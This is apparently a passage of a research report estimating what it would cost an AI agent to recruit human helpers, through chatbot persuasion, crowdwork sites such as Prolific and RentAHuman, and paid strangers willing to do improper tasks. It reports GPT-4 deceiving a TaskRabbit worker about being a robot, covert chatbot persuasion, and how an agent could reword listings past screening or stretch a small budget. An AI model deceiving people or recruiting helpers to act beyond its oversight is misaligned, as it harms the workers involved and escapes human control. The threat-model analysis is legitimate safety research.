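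Charities guard against fading enthusiasm by asking donors for a lasting commitment as soon as they agree to give. A donor who sets up a monthly payment keeps giving until they cancel it, and nobody has to persuade them again. Such donors are valuable enough that one recruitment notice, FundRaising Partners' *Charity Fundraiser* (2026), offers experienced fundraisers up to £100 per sign-up. An average new supporter gives £73 in the first year, so paying £100 makes sense only if donors give more than average or keep giving after that year.

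Some other kinds of help work the same way. Someone who signs a lease for a client has to agree only once, and the lease stays in force after their enthusiasm fades. But each errand takes new effort, so a client who relies on persuasion alone may have to persuade the person again every time.

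## Political persuasion: the cost of getting a hearing

Political campaigns spend heavily on advertising, phone calls and home visits to get voters' attention. A campaign that uses a chatbot also needs their attention, because the chatbot can't persuade voters until they agree to talk to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes this step in its estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. The *Journal of Experimental Political Science* has since published the work, and *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the range for chatbots as $48 to $75.

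Here, a "persuaded voter" means one extra person who supports a policy about a month after hearing the case for it. Chen and colleagues count each as a vote, but they measured opinions, which poorly predicted actions in the petition experiments. So $74 does not buy an effective helper. But a client looking for helpers also has to get people to talk to the chatbot, and that costs the same whatever the chatbot then asks of them.

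### From an advert to a changed mind

The persuasive effects come from two survey experiments with a total of 10,417 people on Prolific. In December 2024, some participants talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or a video about something else. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points, about 5 of which remained five weeks later. The chatbot did equally well whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a teacher called Nicole. In March 2025, the researchers compared a newer model with real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. On average, the model and the adverts persuaded about the same share of people.

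To find out what an audience costs, Chen and colleagues paid for an advert on Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and reached 14,523 accounts, at about 1.4 cents each. The advert drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people went on to say anything to the chatbot, or one for every 264 accounts. Each conversation therefore cost $3.63 in advertising, plus about 5 cents to run the model. With a lasting effect of 5 points, it takes 20 conversations to persuade one voter:

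(k/e + c)/d = ($0.01375/0.00379 + $0.05)/0.05 ≈ $74

Here k is the cost of showing the advert to one person, e is the share who start a conversation, c is the cost of running the model and d is the lasting effect. The cost of attention, k/e (a in the earlier formula), makes up almost 99% of the cost of a conversation. Its estimate is based on only 55 conversations, so chance alone could have put it anywhere between about $2.80 and $4.80.

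A second advert offered $1 for having a conversation. Of the 248 people who took up the offer, 102 talked to the chatbot and the other 59% said nothing. The researchers spent $96.35 on advertising and $168 on gift cards. Including the cost of the model, this was $2.64 per conversation, or $53 per persuaded voter. Since 168 people claimed the $1, at least 66 of them were paid without writing anything to the chatbot. Recruiting people through Prolific cost $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per persuaded voter.

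### The discount on adverts

The $100 for ordinary campaigning is an estimate for YouTube adverts that viewers cannot skip. Campaign professionals told the researchers that these had recently cost about $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents a view. People in the experiments had to watch the video and were told to pay attention, so a real advert would presumably have less effect. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain a day after someone saw such an advert on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

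The researchers reduced the 5-point effect to 1% of its size, noting that real campaign contact often has tiny effects and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion. That leaves 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 views, which cost $100. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect.

This choice decides the comparison, as the following recalculations show. Each changes one input and leaves the rest alone.

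| Input changed | Chatbot, unpaid Meta advert | YouTube advert |
|---|---|---|
| None | $74 | $100 |
| The model costs nothing to run | $73 | $100 |
| Twice as many people start a conversation | $37 | $100 |
| The chatbot keeps 14% of its effect | $526 | $100 |
| The YouTube advert keeps 14% of its effect | $74 | $7 |
| YouTube views cost $8.10 per thousand, the top of Google's own range | $74 | $16 |

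Adverts become cheaper than any of the three chatbot methods if they keep more than about 2% of their effect in the experiments, and all but the most pessimistic experts probably expected them to keep more than that. On the unpaid Meta advert, the chatbot costs more than the $100 estimate if it keeps less than 74% of its effect. Cutting its effect to 14% would probably be too harsh, since someone who types replies is at least paying attention. But assuming the full effect looks generous, because when Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, people on Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came from Meta.

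The researchers present the exercise as a way of setting bounds and acknowledge that both assumptions favour the chatbot, so I would not conclude from it that chatbots are cheaper than adverts. The cost of a conversation, between $2.39 and $3.68, is much better evidence because the researchers recruited people at those prices. If people recruited through Meta signed petitions as readily as the paid participants in the second petition experiment, an extra signature would cost about $19.

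### Reaching many people or a few

Chen and colleagues conclude that traditional methods are still much easier to scale up, because so few people choose to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the US, and a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. Showing the paid Meta advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations in which the user spoke at least twice, and persuade 57,000 people.

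Those figures support the conclusion less well than they seem to. YouTube persuades 500 of every million people reached, hardly more than Meta's 440 or so. Traditional advertising has a large advantage in scale only if it keeps more than 1% of its effect. At 14%, the median expert's estimate, the month on YouTube would persuade 294,000 people. The researchers also suspect that their Meta advert did better than a campaign's would, because a university was running it.

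An agent that wants ten helpers would need 200 conversations even if only one in twenty produced a helper, and these would cost $478 at the Prolific price. The shortage of willing listeners is a serious obstacle to winning an election with a chatbot, which requires reaching millions of people, but a minor one to recruiting a handful. A small spending cap could still stop the agent, since $100 would pay for about 42 conversations and produce two helpers.

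### How many people answer

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI to text voters who had not asked to hear from them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* gives figures from Vector Political, a Democratic firm that trains AI agents for campaigns, and from Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia whose campaign told voters at the start that they were texting with a chatbot. The shares who talked were close to those for the paid Meta advert:

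| Approach | Accounts reached or texts sent | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advert, unpaid | 14,523 | 55 | 0.4% |
| Meta advert, $1 offered | 8,253 | 102 | 1.2% |
| Vector Political's texts | over 3 million | over 35,000 | 1.2% |
| Parsi campaign's texts | 23,000 | about 400 | 1.7% |

The comparison is rough, since a campaign may text the same voter more than once, and the firm and the campaign supplied their own numbers. At Vector's rate, it takes about 86 texts to start a conversation, so texting is cheaper than the unpaid Meta advert if a text costs less than about 4 cents.

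According to Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, which works out to one or two people per thousand texts. People often leave gaps between texts, so an hour of texting may involve much less than an hour of attention. Still, one woman told the agent a story about her parents' racism that she said she had never shared with anyone. Convos.ai, whose software Vector sometimes uses, scores each voter from 0 to 100 on how strongly they support the candidate, so that campaigns know whom to contact again. A client could look for sympathetic helpers in the same way, and the conversations would cost little once people had replied.

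AI makes messages cheap to produce, but showing them to people is expensive. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that sponsors spent more than $187 million promoting close to 300 AI-generated adverts in the midterms, an average of over $600,000 each. Covert foreign operations mostly tried to attract an audience without paying for one, and had little success. Three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles.

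Simon (2026) says in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuading people is the easy part and getting their attention is the difficult one. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power seen in studies has not carried over to the real world at all. The lack of visible effects is weak evidence for this claim. If each of Vector's 35,000 text conversations had the full 5-point effect found in experiments, they would have persuaded 1,750 people, too few to notice in the results of a national election.

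### Newer models

The $74 estimate uses models from 2024 and early 2025, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI is now more persuasive than human experts. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first experiment, run in August 2025, four models raised support for the college-fees policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. They also moved opinion against a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advert tested earlier.

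The chatbots beat the campaign's video advert in August because the advert did worse than it had in March 2025, when the two roughly tied. In March, the older chatbot raised support for the college-fees policy by 20.3 points and the advert raised it by 19.1. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect grew only from 12.5 points in March to 13.6 in August. The samples differed, so small changes mean little, but the newer models wrote about twice as many words per conversation and were hardly more persuasive.

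Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model in August, had an effect of 22.4 points on college fees. If that effect faded in the same proportion as in the December 2024 experiment, from 13 points to 5, about 8.6 points would last and the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $74 to about $43. Little of that saving comes from the newer model, because the March 2025 chatbot's effect of 20.3 points would bring the cost down to about $47 under the same assumption. Doubling the number of people who start talking to the chatbot would save more, bringing the cost to $37 even if the lasting effect stayed at 5 points.

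Chen, Kalla and Le measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, so their study doesn't show how long the newer models' effects last. The assumption that 5 of 13 points survive about a month seems reasonable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an early version of the large study of 19 models, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after one month. In the follow-up to the experiments with debaters and canvassers, typically five to ten months later, only about 15% of the effect on opinions remained. At that rate, 13 points would shrink to 1.9 and the cost per persuaded voter would exceed $190. A client who wants something done the same afternoon could count the full 13 points, which lowers the cost to about $28.

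### Persuasion inside a chatbot people already use

Many people already talk to a chatbot every day, so its owner could in principle have it slip arguments into ordinary conversations without paying extra for their attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people over eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

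Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert effect may be due to chance. If the three groups were the same size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.044 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would make the estimate more precise, but perhaps not enough to rule out zero.

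Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation. An effect of 1 point could still matter to a company with ten million users, since it would change 100,000 minds, but the company would risk discovery for eight weeks.

The effect may be small because the policy came up so rarely that people heard few arguments, or because arguments work less well when the chatbot has to disguise them. The shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues favours the first explanation. Their chatbot successfully steered people towards sponsored books without their knowing about the sponsorship, but everyone had come to choose a book, so it never had to wait for a chance to recommend one. Choosing a free book is much easier than changing a political opinion, though, so the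 comparison doesn't rule out the second explanation.

A model's own political leanings seem to have little effect on people's views unless the model is told to argue for a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models persuaded people when given that instruction, but that ordinary informative conversations had no detectable effect.

Covert persuasion is even less suited to recruiting helpers. A chatbot can hide an argument inside an answer about something else, but if it needs a parcel collected, it eventually has to ask somebody, who can refuse or report the request. Weeks of hidden argument could at most make that person more likely to agree. An agent that does not control a popular chatbot lacks even this option. It has to buy attention at a few dollars per conversation or go where people already look for requests from strangers, such as websites that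 offer paid work.

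## Paid tasks online: Mechanical Turk, Prolific and RentAHuman

*Crowdwork* consists of small paid tasks that strangers do through an online platform. Workers come to the platform looking for requests, so the cost of getting their attention, *a* in the cost formula, is close to zero. The client spends most of the money on workers' pay and the platform's fee.

### The price of crowdwork

Prolific, through which most of the experiments above recruited participants, requires clients to pay at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends £9 or $12. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, companies pay a fee of about 43% on top of that, while universities and nonprofits pay 33%. A ten-minute task at $12 an hour therefore costs a company $2.86, of which the worker gets $2. Clients pay nothing for people who give up or run out of time. Prolific calculates the hourly rate from the median time people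 take, so clients can't get round the minimum by describing a long task as a short one.

Average pay on Prolific in the six months before early 2025 was somewhat above the recommended rate, according to Prolific's *Promoting Participant wellbeing and engagement*.

In the second petition experiment, pay came to £7.11 per extra signature. Prolific's fee raises that to £9.48 for a university and £10.16 for a company.

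Longer tasks cost more per hour. Prolific cites research by Aksoy and Nevo (2025) that suggests paying about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 an hour for 30-minute studies. At these rates, a 15-minute task costs $3.13 and a 30-minute task costs $8. Studies that pay less can still find participants, but they attract a narrower range of people. Prolific has a reason to encourage higher pay, since its fee is a percentage of what participants earn.

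Amazon Mechanical Turk, the older and once much better known site, had no minimum hourly rate. At its peak, more than 500,000 people had signed up, and they typically earned a few cents per task, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examined 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers and found median earnings of about $2 an hour. Only 4% of the workers made more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. These figures count some unpaid time, such as searching for tasks and doing work that clients rejected. The average client paid more than $11 an hour, but the lowest-paying clients posted far more of the work.

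Those prices no longer apply, because Amazon closed the site on 30 September 2026, according to *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2026). By then, clients could no longer assume that a person was doing the work. TechRadar mentions a Swiss study from 2023 in which 46% of workers had used AI for their tasks. A worker who passes a task to a chatbot is of little use to an AI client, which could have produced the same answer itself. It has more reason to pay for things a chatbot can't supply, such as a person's presence at an address.

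### Paying more for the same task

A client who needs more workers can offer more money. Economists measure how well this works by the *elasticity of labour supply*, which is roughly the percentage by which the number of workers rises when pay rises by 1%. This elasticity ought to be high for a single client on a large platform, because workers can switch to a better-paid task with a click.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, found the opposite on Mechanical Turk. They analysed a large collection of tasks from the site, using a statistical method designed to separate the effect of pay from other differences between tasks. They also reanalysed five experiments that varied pay at random. Both approaches gave elasticities of around 0.1.

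If the elasticity, ε, stays the same at every level of pay, then

N₂/N₁ = (w₂/w₁)^ε

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of workers who take the task at pay w₁ and w₂. Suppose 100 people a day take a task that pays $1. If the client doubles the pay, the number rises by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 1.07, to 107. The daily bill goes from $100 to $214, so the seven extra workers cost about $16 each. If the client instead cuts the pay to 50 cents, 93 people a day still take the task and the bill drops to about $47.

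An agent with a small budget and no deadline would therefore do best to pay little and wait. At 50 cents, it would need just under 26 hours to find 100 workers, instead of 24 at $1. Doubling the number of workers per day by raising pay alone would require paying 1,024 times as much, though the formula is unreliable that far from the prices Dube and colleagues studied.

The same elasticity helps explain why earnings on the site were so low. In the standard economic model, an employer with this kind of power over pay makes the most profit by offering ε/(1 + ε) of what an extra worker's output is worth, where ε is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.1, that is 9%. Many workers also had few alternatives. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes turning to the site in 2015, after an illness made working from home necessary, and having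 no real choice about the pay. Others were carers, single parents or people with disabilities.

The estimate applies to small tasks at a computer. Workers' willingness to run errands is likely to depend more on pay because they have their own expenses. Someone who spends $15 on a taxi has to put up 30 flyers at 50 cents each to break even. An elasticity for ordinary tasks also doesn't show whether more money makes people more likely to agree to improper ones, which the next section covers.

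### Errands for an AI client

In 2023 OpenAI reported a safety test in which its model GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Researchers carried out the model's steps on the website. The worker asked whether the client was a robot, and solved the puzzle after GPT-4 falsely claimed to have poor eyesight.

RentAHuman, which the software engineers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched in February 2026, lets agents do the hiring themselves. People create profiles with their location, skills and hourly rate. An agent can search the profiles and message someone, or post a listing and choose among the applicants. The site holds the client's money until the client approves proof of the work, such as a photo. It adds an 18% fee to the client's bill, so a $100 errand costs $118, according to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*.

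Shortly after the launch, most visible profiles asked for between $25 and $70 an hour, with many around $50, according to Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks*. Clubic later saw profiles at $10, $25 and $50. Anyone can type in a rate, so these figures show what people hoped to earn. The prices that clients offered for particular errands are more useful:

| Errand | Offer | What happened |
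|---|---|---|
| Hold a sign in a Budapest square for two hours | $70 | Somebody did it and got the money |
| Walk in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes, on video | €9 | Somebody did it |
| Deliver flowers and marketing material to an AI company | $110 | The worker hesitated |
| Listen to a podcast and post about it | $10 | The client never answered the application |
| Put up flyers | 50 cents each | The worker turned up, but the flyers were not ready |

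iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) is the source for the first two examples. The client in Budapest was the artist Peter Weiler, and the sign said that an AI had hired the person holding it. With the 18% fee, the $70 errand comes to $82.60, or about $41 an hour. The Porto listing gave no reason for walking in circles, but somebody took the job. The rate works out at €54 an hour, not counting travel time.

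The other three come from a test by Reece Rogers, a Wired reporter who spent two days in February looking for work on the site. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarises the results. Rogers asked for only $5 an hour, but no agent made an offer, so Rogers began applying for listings. After Rogers hesitated over the flowers, the agent sent ten messages in 24 hours and then an email. For the flyers, Rogers took a taxi to the meeting point, but the contact changed the location during the ride. All three jobs turned out to be advertising for AI startups.

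The flower task is the only case in the table where the worker was the obstacle, and an agent's persistence seems to have made things worse. Rogers wrote that the constant messages were off-putting. An agent can easily send a tenth message, but doing so can make the person less likely to agree.

### What clients asked for

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), the independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 task listings that were public on RentAHuman on 20 February, most of them from the site's first days. Clients had posted 99 of the 303 through software connections rather than the website's form.

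A person can also post through such a connection, so the 99 listings may not have come from autonomous agents. Some do look automated. One account posted 20 listings, half of them within 28 seconds of the one before, under display names that included "Claude" and "User". Another asked workers to send results to an address that works only on the client's own computer, a mistake a person would be unlikely to make. Conversely, an agent can operate an ordinary web browser, and its listings would then count as human.

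Workers had no good way to tell what type of client had posted a listing. The site has a label for this, but it read "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software.

In RentAHuman's first weeks, the median offer was $25 per worker and more than a third of the offers were below $10, excluding two joke offers of around $1 million each. Over 90% of the listings allowed remote work, even though the site was meant for hiring people to do physical tasks.

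Mehta and Deshkumar each read every listing and judged whether it posed a security risk. They sorted the risky ones into six groups:

| Type of task | Listings | Median offer |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering or checking information | 12 | $10 |
| Creating or supplying accounts | 8 | $13 |
| Fake engagement on social media | 5 | $1 |
| Sign-ups for referral bonuses | 5 | $4 |
| Posing as someone else at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
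| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 |

The $25 that the researchers' summary gives as the median price of abuse is the median for all the listings, including harmless ones. Thirty of the 35 listings in the table belong to groups with medians of $13 or less, so most of the abusive work seems to have paid less than the ordinary work.

Clients may also have offered little because the work was quick. Following an account takes seconds, so $1 is a good hourly rate. A longer task, posing as another person for 30 hours, would have paid $1,800.

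The number of abusive listings is uncertain. The groups add up to 35, or 12% of all listings, but Mehta and Deshkumar counted 51, or 17%, when they tested their screening rules. They had initially disagreed about 24 listings, which is a lot compared with either count. The largest group also includes some errands that look innocent on their own, such as phoning a public library to check its opening hours or bringing someone a cold drink in Barcelona. The researchers worried about what an automated system might do with many such errands. Without that group, 23 listings remain, or under 8%. They cite earlier research that classed about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a conventional site for hiring people, as abusive, so RentAHuman may not have been unusually bad.

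### Screening the listings

RentAHuman appears to have had no working content screening in those weeks. To see what simple screening would catch, Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules based on certain words and on combinations such as low pay and many places. The rules flagged 52 listings, 51 of which the researchers had judged abusive.

The rules would probably work less well on new listings, because the researchers tested them only on the 303 listings they had read and labelled before writing them. They also left obvious spam and test posts out of the count of false alarms. They acknowledge that a careful client could word a listing differently, which takes an agent almost no effort.

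One rule, which flagged listings that offered many places at low pay, produced 34 of the 51 correct hits. It worked well on RentAHuman because the site had few legitimate clients who wanted hundreds of people. On Prolific, an ordinary survey might offer 500 places at $2 each, so the same rule would overwhelm a moderator with false alarms.

Even weak screening can matter to a client with a small budget if, with each blocked listing, the client also loses an account and has to spend time setting up another. In the cost formula, a blocked listing then works like a report, with a loss L that depends on how easily the client can start again.

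### Many applicants, few filled places

At the time of the download, RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places in total, because a single listing can have places for hundreds of people.

Mehta and Deshkumar give two totals for the applications these listings received, 50,953 in the text and 29,953 in a table. The table's figures for each posting channel add up to 29,953, but the researchers don't explain the larger total. They also give conflicting figures for filled places: 295 in the text, which is 2.4% of 12,049, and a fill rate of 0.8% in the table, or about 96 places. Depending on which figures are right, the site had about 100 to 530 applications for every place filled.

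Listings drew plenty of applicants, with a median of 29 each, and at least 5% of views led to an application. By comparison, 0.4% of the accounts that an unpaid advert reached on Meta went on to talk to a chatbot. Some people probably viewed the same listing twice, but the difference is still large, and the clients paid nothing for advertising.

The low fill rate exaggerates how hard it was to hire one person. A few listings with hundreds of places each dominate the total, and nine partly filled listings, mostly social media campaigns, account for 194 of the 295 filled places. Counting listings instead of places gives a different result:

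| Status on 20 February | Listings |
|---|---|
| Open | 168 |
| Cancelled | 50 |
| Assigned to a worker | 39 |
| Marked as completed | 37 |
| Partly filled | 9 |

Thirty-five of the 37 completed listings showed no filled places. If those 35 led to no hires, then 50 of the 303 listings, or about one in six, led to at least one. Many of the open listings were only days old and could still have led to a hire later.

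The 35 empty completions might be a sign that clients are cheating applicants. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot. The client never accepted the application and never paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that clients systematically get free work from applicants this way and then close the listing. With a single trial, it is hard to tell whether this explains the empty completions or whether clients were testing the site, changed their minds or hired someone elsewhere.

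If applicants often did the task before being accepted, clients could have got simple tasks done very cheaply, but only until applicants learned to wait. iProfesional also reports on people who found no work on the site or did not get paid. A client who pays reliably may have to offer more, or settle for fewer applicants, because other clients have not paid.

For a client who does pay, reaching people and talking to them costs close to nothing, so the formula shrinks to

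C = 1.18w + v/q

assuming that the client pays only for acceptable work and that nobody reports it. The median offer of $25 becomes $29.50 with the fee. If checking costs 50 cents and half of the workers deliver, as in the invented example near the beginning, the total is $30.50. That is close to the $27 in the example, but there $20 went on attention and only $5 on pay. A $100 cap still buys three helpers.

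### After the launch

The number of profiles kept rising, although most of the growth came early. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives 776,000 sign-ups in July, and in December RentAHuman's home page advertised more than 787,000. About two thirds of those people had therefore joined in the first two or three weeks, when the site was in the news. (Clubic saw a figure of over 800,000, so the count may also have gone down at some point.)

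Figures for completed work are much harder to find. Tani said in March that workers had done more than 5,500 jobs (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). The site then had over 590,000 workers, or about 107 for every job done. Three weeks earlier, Mehta and Deshkumar had found only 295 places filled. The public listings leave out deleted listings and jobs that clients arranged by direct message, which may explain part of the gap, but nobody outside the company has checked Tani's number.

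No later total seems to be public. In December, the home page gave the number of profiles and countries but not jobs. Clubic points out that the profile counter doesn't show how many people have earned money. In October, Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, judged the site's success "symbolic for now".

Its income doesn't settle the matter either. In *RentAHuman*, a profile by Y Combinator, the startup investor that backs the company, Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch. Recurring revenue usually means subscriptions, and Becher mentions one at $9.99 a month for workers who want a verified account. About 2,000 subscribers would produce $20,000 a month. By comparison, an 18% fee on 5,500 jobs at $25 comes to about $25,000 in total. In its first weeks, the site may have earned as much from workers' subscriptions as from fees on jobs.

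As far as anyone could tell, autonomous agents were still a minority of the clients in October. Liteplo told reporters that the people who run or use agents usually post the listings. iProfesional describes an analysis of 779 listings, 87% of which were labeled "human". That label was nearly useless in February and still relies on what clients declare about themselves, so the true share of agents could be higher.

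### A young market or a lasting difficulty

Much of the gap between profiles and jobs seems to come from a shortage of clients. A few days after the launch, the site claimed 81,000 workers and around 80 active agents, or about a thousand workers per agent, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. If the 779 listings in October were most of those on the site, there were still about a thousand profiles per listing.

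Outlier, an older platform of similar size, shows how much such a workforce can earn when clients have steady work for it. It pays people to write and grade answers for AI companies. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* reports that Outlier claims over 900,000 registered workers and more than $600 million in payments, or about $670 per registered worker. RentAHuman's 5,500 jobs at $25 each come to 23 cents per person, and even at $100 each they would come to less than a dollar. Outlier has had longer to accumulate payments, but time alone is unlikely to explain a difference of several hundredfold.

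RentAHuman has been moving towards the same kind of customer. Its Y Combinator profile lists current uses that include recording household chores to train robots and collecting photos in shops, as well as an experimental laundromat with an AI manager. If companies bring in enough of this work, more people will keep checking the site, which would make it easier for an agent with a single errand to find a helper.

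At first the site paid only in cryptocurrency, and few workers had connected a digital wallet. It now also pays through card and bank transfers, though these exclude some people too. The lawyer in Iran who wrote the JURIST article tried to register and learned that paid listings were not available there. But an agent that needs someone in Budapest or Porto does not depend on workers in countries under sanctions.

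Distance is likely to remain a problem for longer, because an errand needs someone nearby, while anyone in the world can fill in a survey. Spread evenly over the world's population, 787,000 profiles would be about one for every 10,000 people, or a hundred in a city of a million. If one in twenty of those hundred people still looks at the site, the city has five possible helpers, some of whom will be at work or dislike the job. Large cities in rich countries probably have many more, and small towns may have none.

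Errands also take more organising than online tasks. A worker accepted the flyer job at 50 cents a flyer, but it failed because the client changed the meeting point and did not have the flyers ready. An agent has to coordinate a handover without being there, and it may depend on another person to supply the goods. It can judge the work only by the proof the worker sends. Better models will probably plan handovers better, but they will still need someone to bring the goods.

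The available figures don't give a completion rate for errands. Tani's figure of 5,500 jobs counts only successes, and many of the February listings may never have been serious offers. The errands in Budapest and Porto show that people will do odd errands for a client they have never met, at $35 to $60 an hour before fees, but reporters had more reason to write about those two than about listings that nobody answered. To measure the rate, somebody would have to post a few hundred ordinary errands in different cities at a fair price, hire an applicant for each and count how many were done.

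## Questionable requests: how many paid strangers comply

The errands in Budapest and Porto were odd, but nobody had much reason to object to them. A client who wants something improper has to find people who don't object, and may have to pay them more. Researchers have measured how many people comply by offering strangers money to run an unknown program, pass on what looked like somebody's card details, or cheat for a client. Between a fifth and two thirds complied, depending on the pay and how bad the request looked.

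### Running an unknown program

In autumn 2010, Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *It’s All About The Benjamins*, offered workers on Mechanical Turk money to download a program and run it for an hour. Workers had to accept a consent form for a research project, but the project was fictitious and no university website mentioned it. The description did not explain what the program did, which was to run a timer and collect some information about the computer. The offer started at 1 cent and rose every week, reaching $1 in the fifth week.

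| Pay | People who viewed the task | Ran the program | Ran it for the full hour | Viewers per full hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 22% | 13% | 7.7 |
| $0.05 | 272 | 22% | 14% | 7.2 |
| $0.10 | 363 | 20% | 13% | 7.4 |
| $0.50 | 823 | 36% | 29% | 3.4 |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 43% | 35% | 2.8 |

The program displayed a payment code only at the end of the hour, so the client paid the amount in the first column for each person who finished and nothing for those who refused. The code also made checking easy, which mattered most at low pay. At 1 cent, 46.5% of submitted codes were invalid, compared with 14.8% at $1.

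Raising the offer from 1 cent to 10 cents made no clear difference to how many people finished. Raising it from 10 cents to $1 increased the number from 49 to 390, about eight times as many people for ten times the pay. That is an elasticity of about 0.9, compared with around 0.1 for ordinary tasks on the same site. Part of the increase came from more people viewing the task, because many workers would not open one that paid less than 50 cents.

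The higher payments were also offered later, when users of workers' forums were already vouching for the task because the client paid on time. This probably makes the effect of pay look larger than it was. On the other hand, nobody could get paid twice, so the keenest workers were no longer available for the later offers.

Recruiting more helpers meant paying all of them more. At 50 cents each, 239 people finished, for a total of about $120. At $1 each, 390 people finished, for a total of $390, so each of the 151 extra people cost about $1.79.

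Higher pay attracted more cautious people. In a survey afterwards, those who had earned 50 cents or $1 rated the danger of running programs from Mechanical Turk at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 2.4 among those who had earned less. The higher-paid group was also more likely to have an up-to-date version of Windows. About 70% of the 513 people who answered the survey knew that running unknown programs was dangerous, even though they had just run one. For half of the downloads, newer versions of Windows showed a warning and asked for permission to continue, but this had no detectable effect on how many people went ahead.

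Slightly more people were probably willing to comply than the table shows. The program ran only on Windows, so anyone who viewed the task but used a different system was counted as refusing, as was anyone whose firewall stopped the program from reporting back.

Even these prices were not unusually low for a criminal, who could buy hijacked computers at the time for as little as 3 or 4 cents each.

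### Passing on someone else's details

Running an unknown program mainly puts your own computer at risk. *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* describes tests by Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar of requests that could harm somebody else. They recruited 1,140 workers on Mechanical Turk and paid them 5 cents each for a short typing job. Workers could earn another 5 cents by reporting back to what looked like a different client, though the researchers were behind both requests.

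When this client asked workers only to confirm that the typing was finished, 73.8% did. When it asked for the details of a payment card they had seen during the job, 62.1% supplied them if the card was obviously fake and 32.8% if it looked real.

Some of the other two thirds probably had no objection to the request, since about a quarter of workers failed to report back even when the client asked for no information. The obviously fake card is a better comparison, because the request was otherwise the same. Making the card look real cut compliance by nearly half, so the client needed about 3.0 workers for each one who complied, instead of 1.6.

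When the client asked workers to sabotage the typing job by entering a plainly wrong answer, fewer took part than when the client suggested a plausible answer. Only 28% of those who did the job entered the wrong answer, and the rest typed the right one. In the cost formula, the rest count as people who agreed but did not deliver, and a client who couldn't see their answers would have paid them anyway. At 5 cents per worker, that client would have paid about 18 cents per false answer.

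Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015), in *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, found that roughly a third of workers would pass on potentially sensitive information, and that raising the pay doubled this share. Two thirds is close to the 62.1% who passed on details of the obviously fake card for 5 cents, so the higher pay seems to have overcome most or all of the reluctance that the real-looking card caused.

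Recruiting workers would still be cheap even if pay had to rise sharply. Suppose doubling compliance required a tenfold increase in pay, from 5 cents to 50 cents. Out of 300 workers, 100 would comply at the lower rate, for $5 in total, and 200 at the higher rate, for $100. Each of the extra 100 workers would therefore cost 95 cents.

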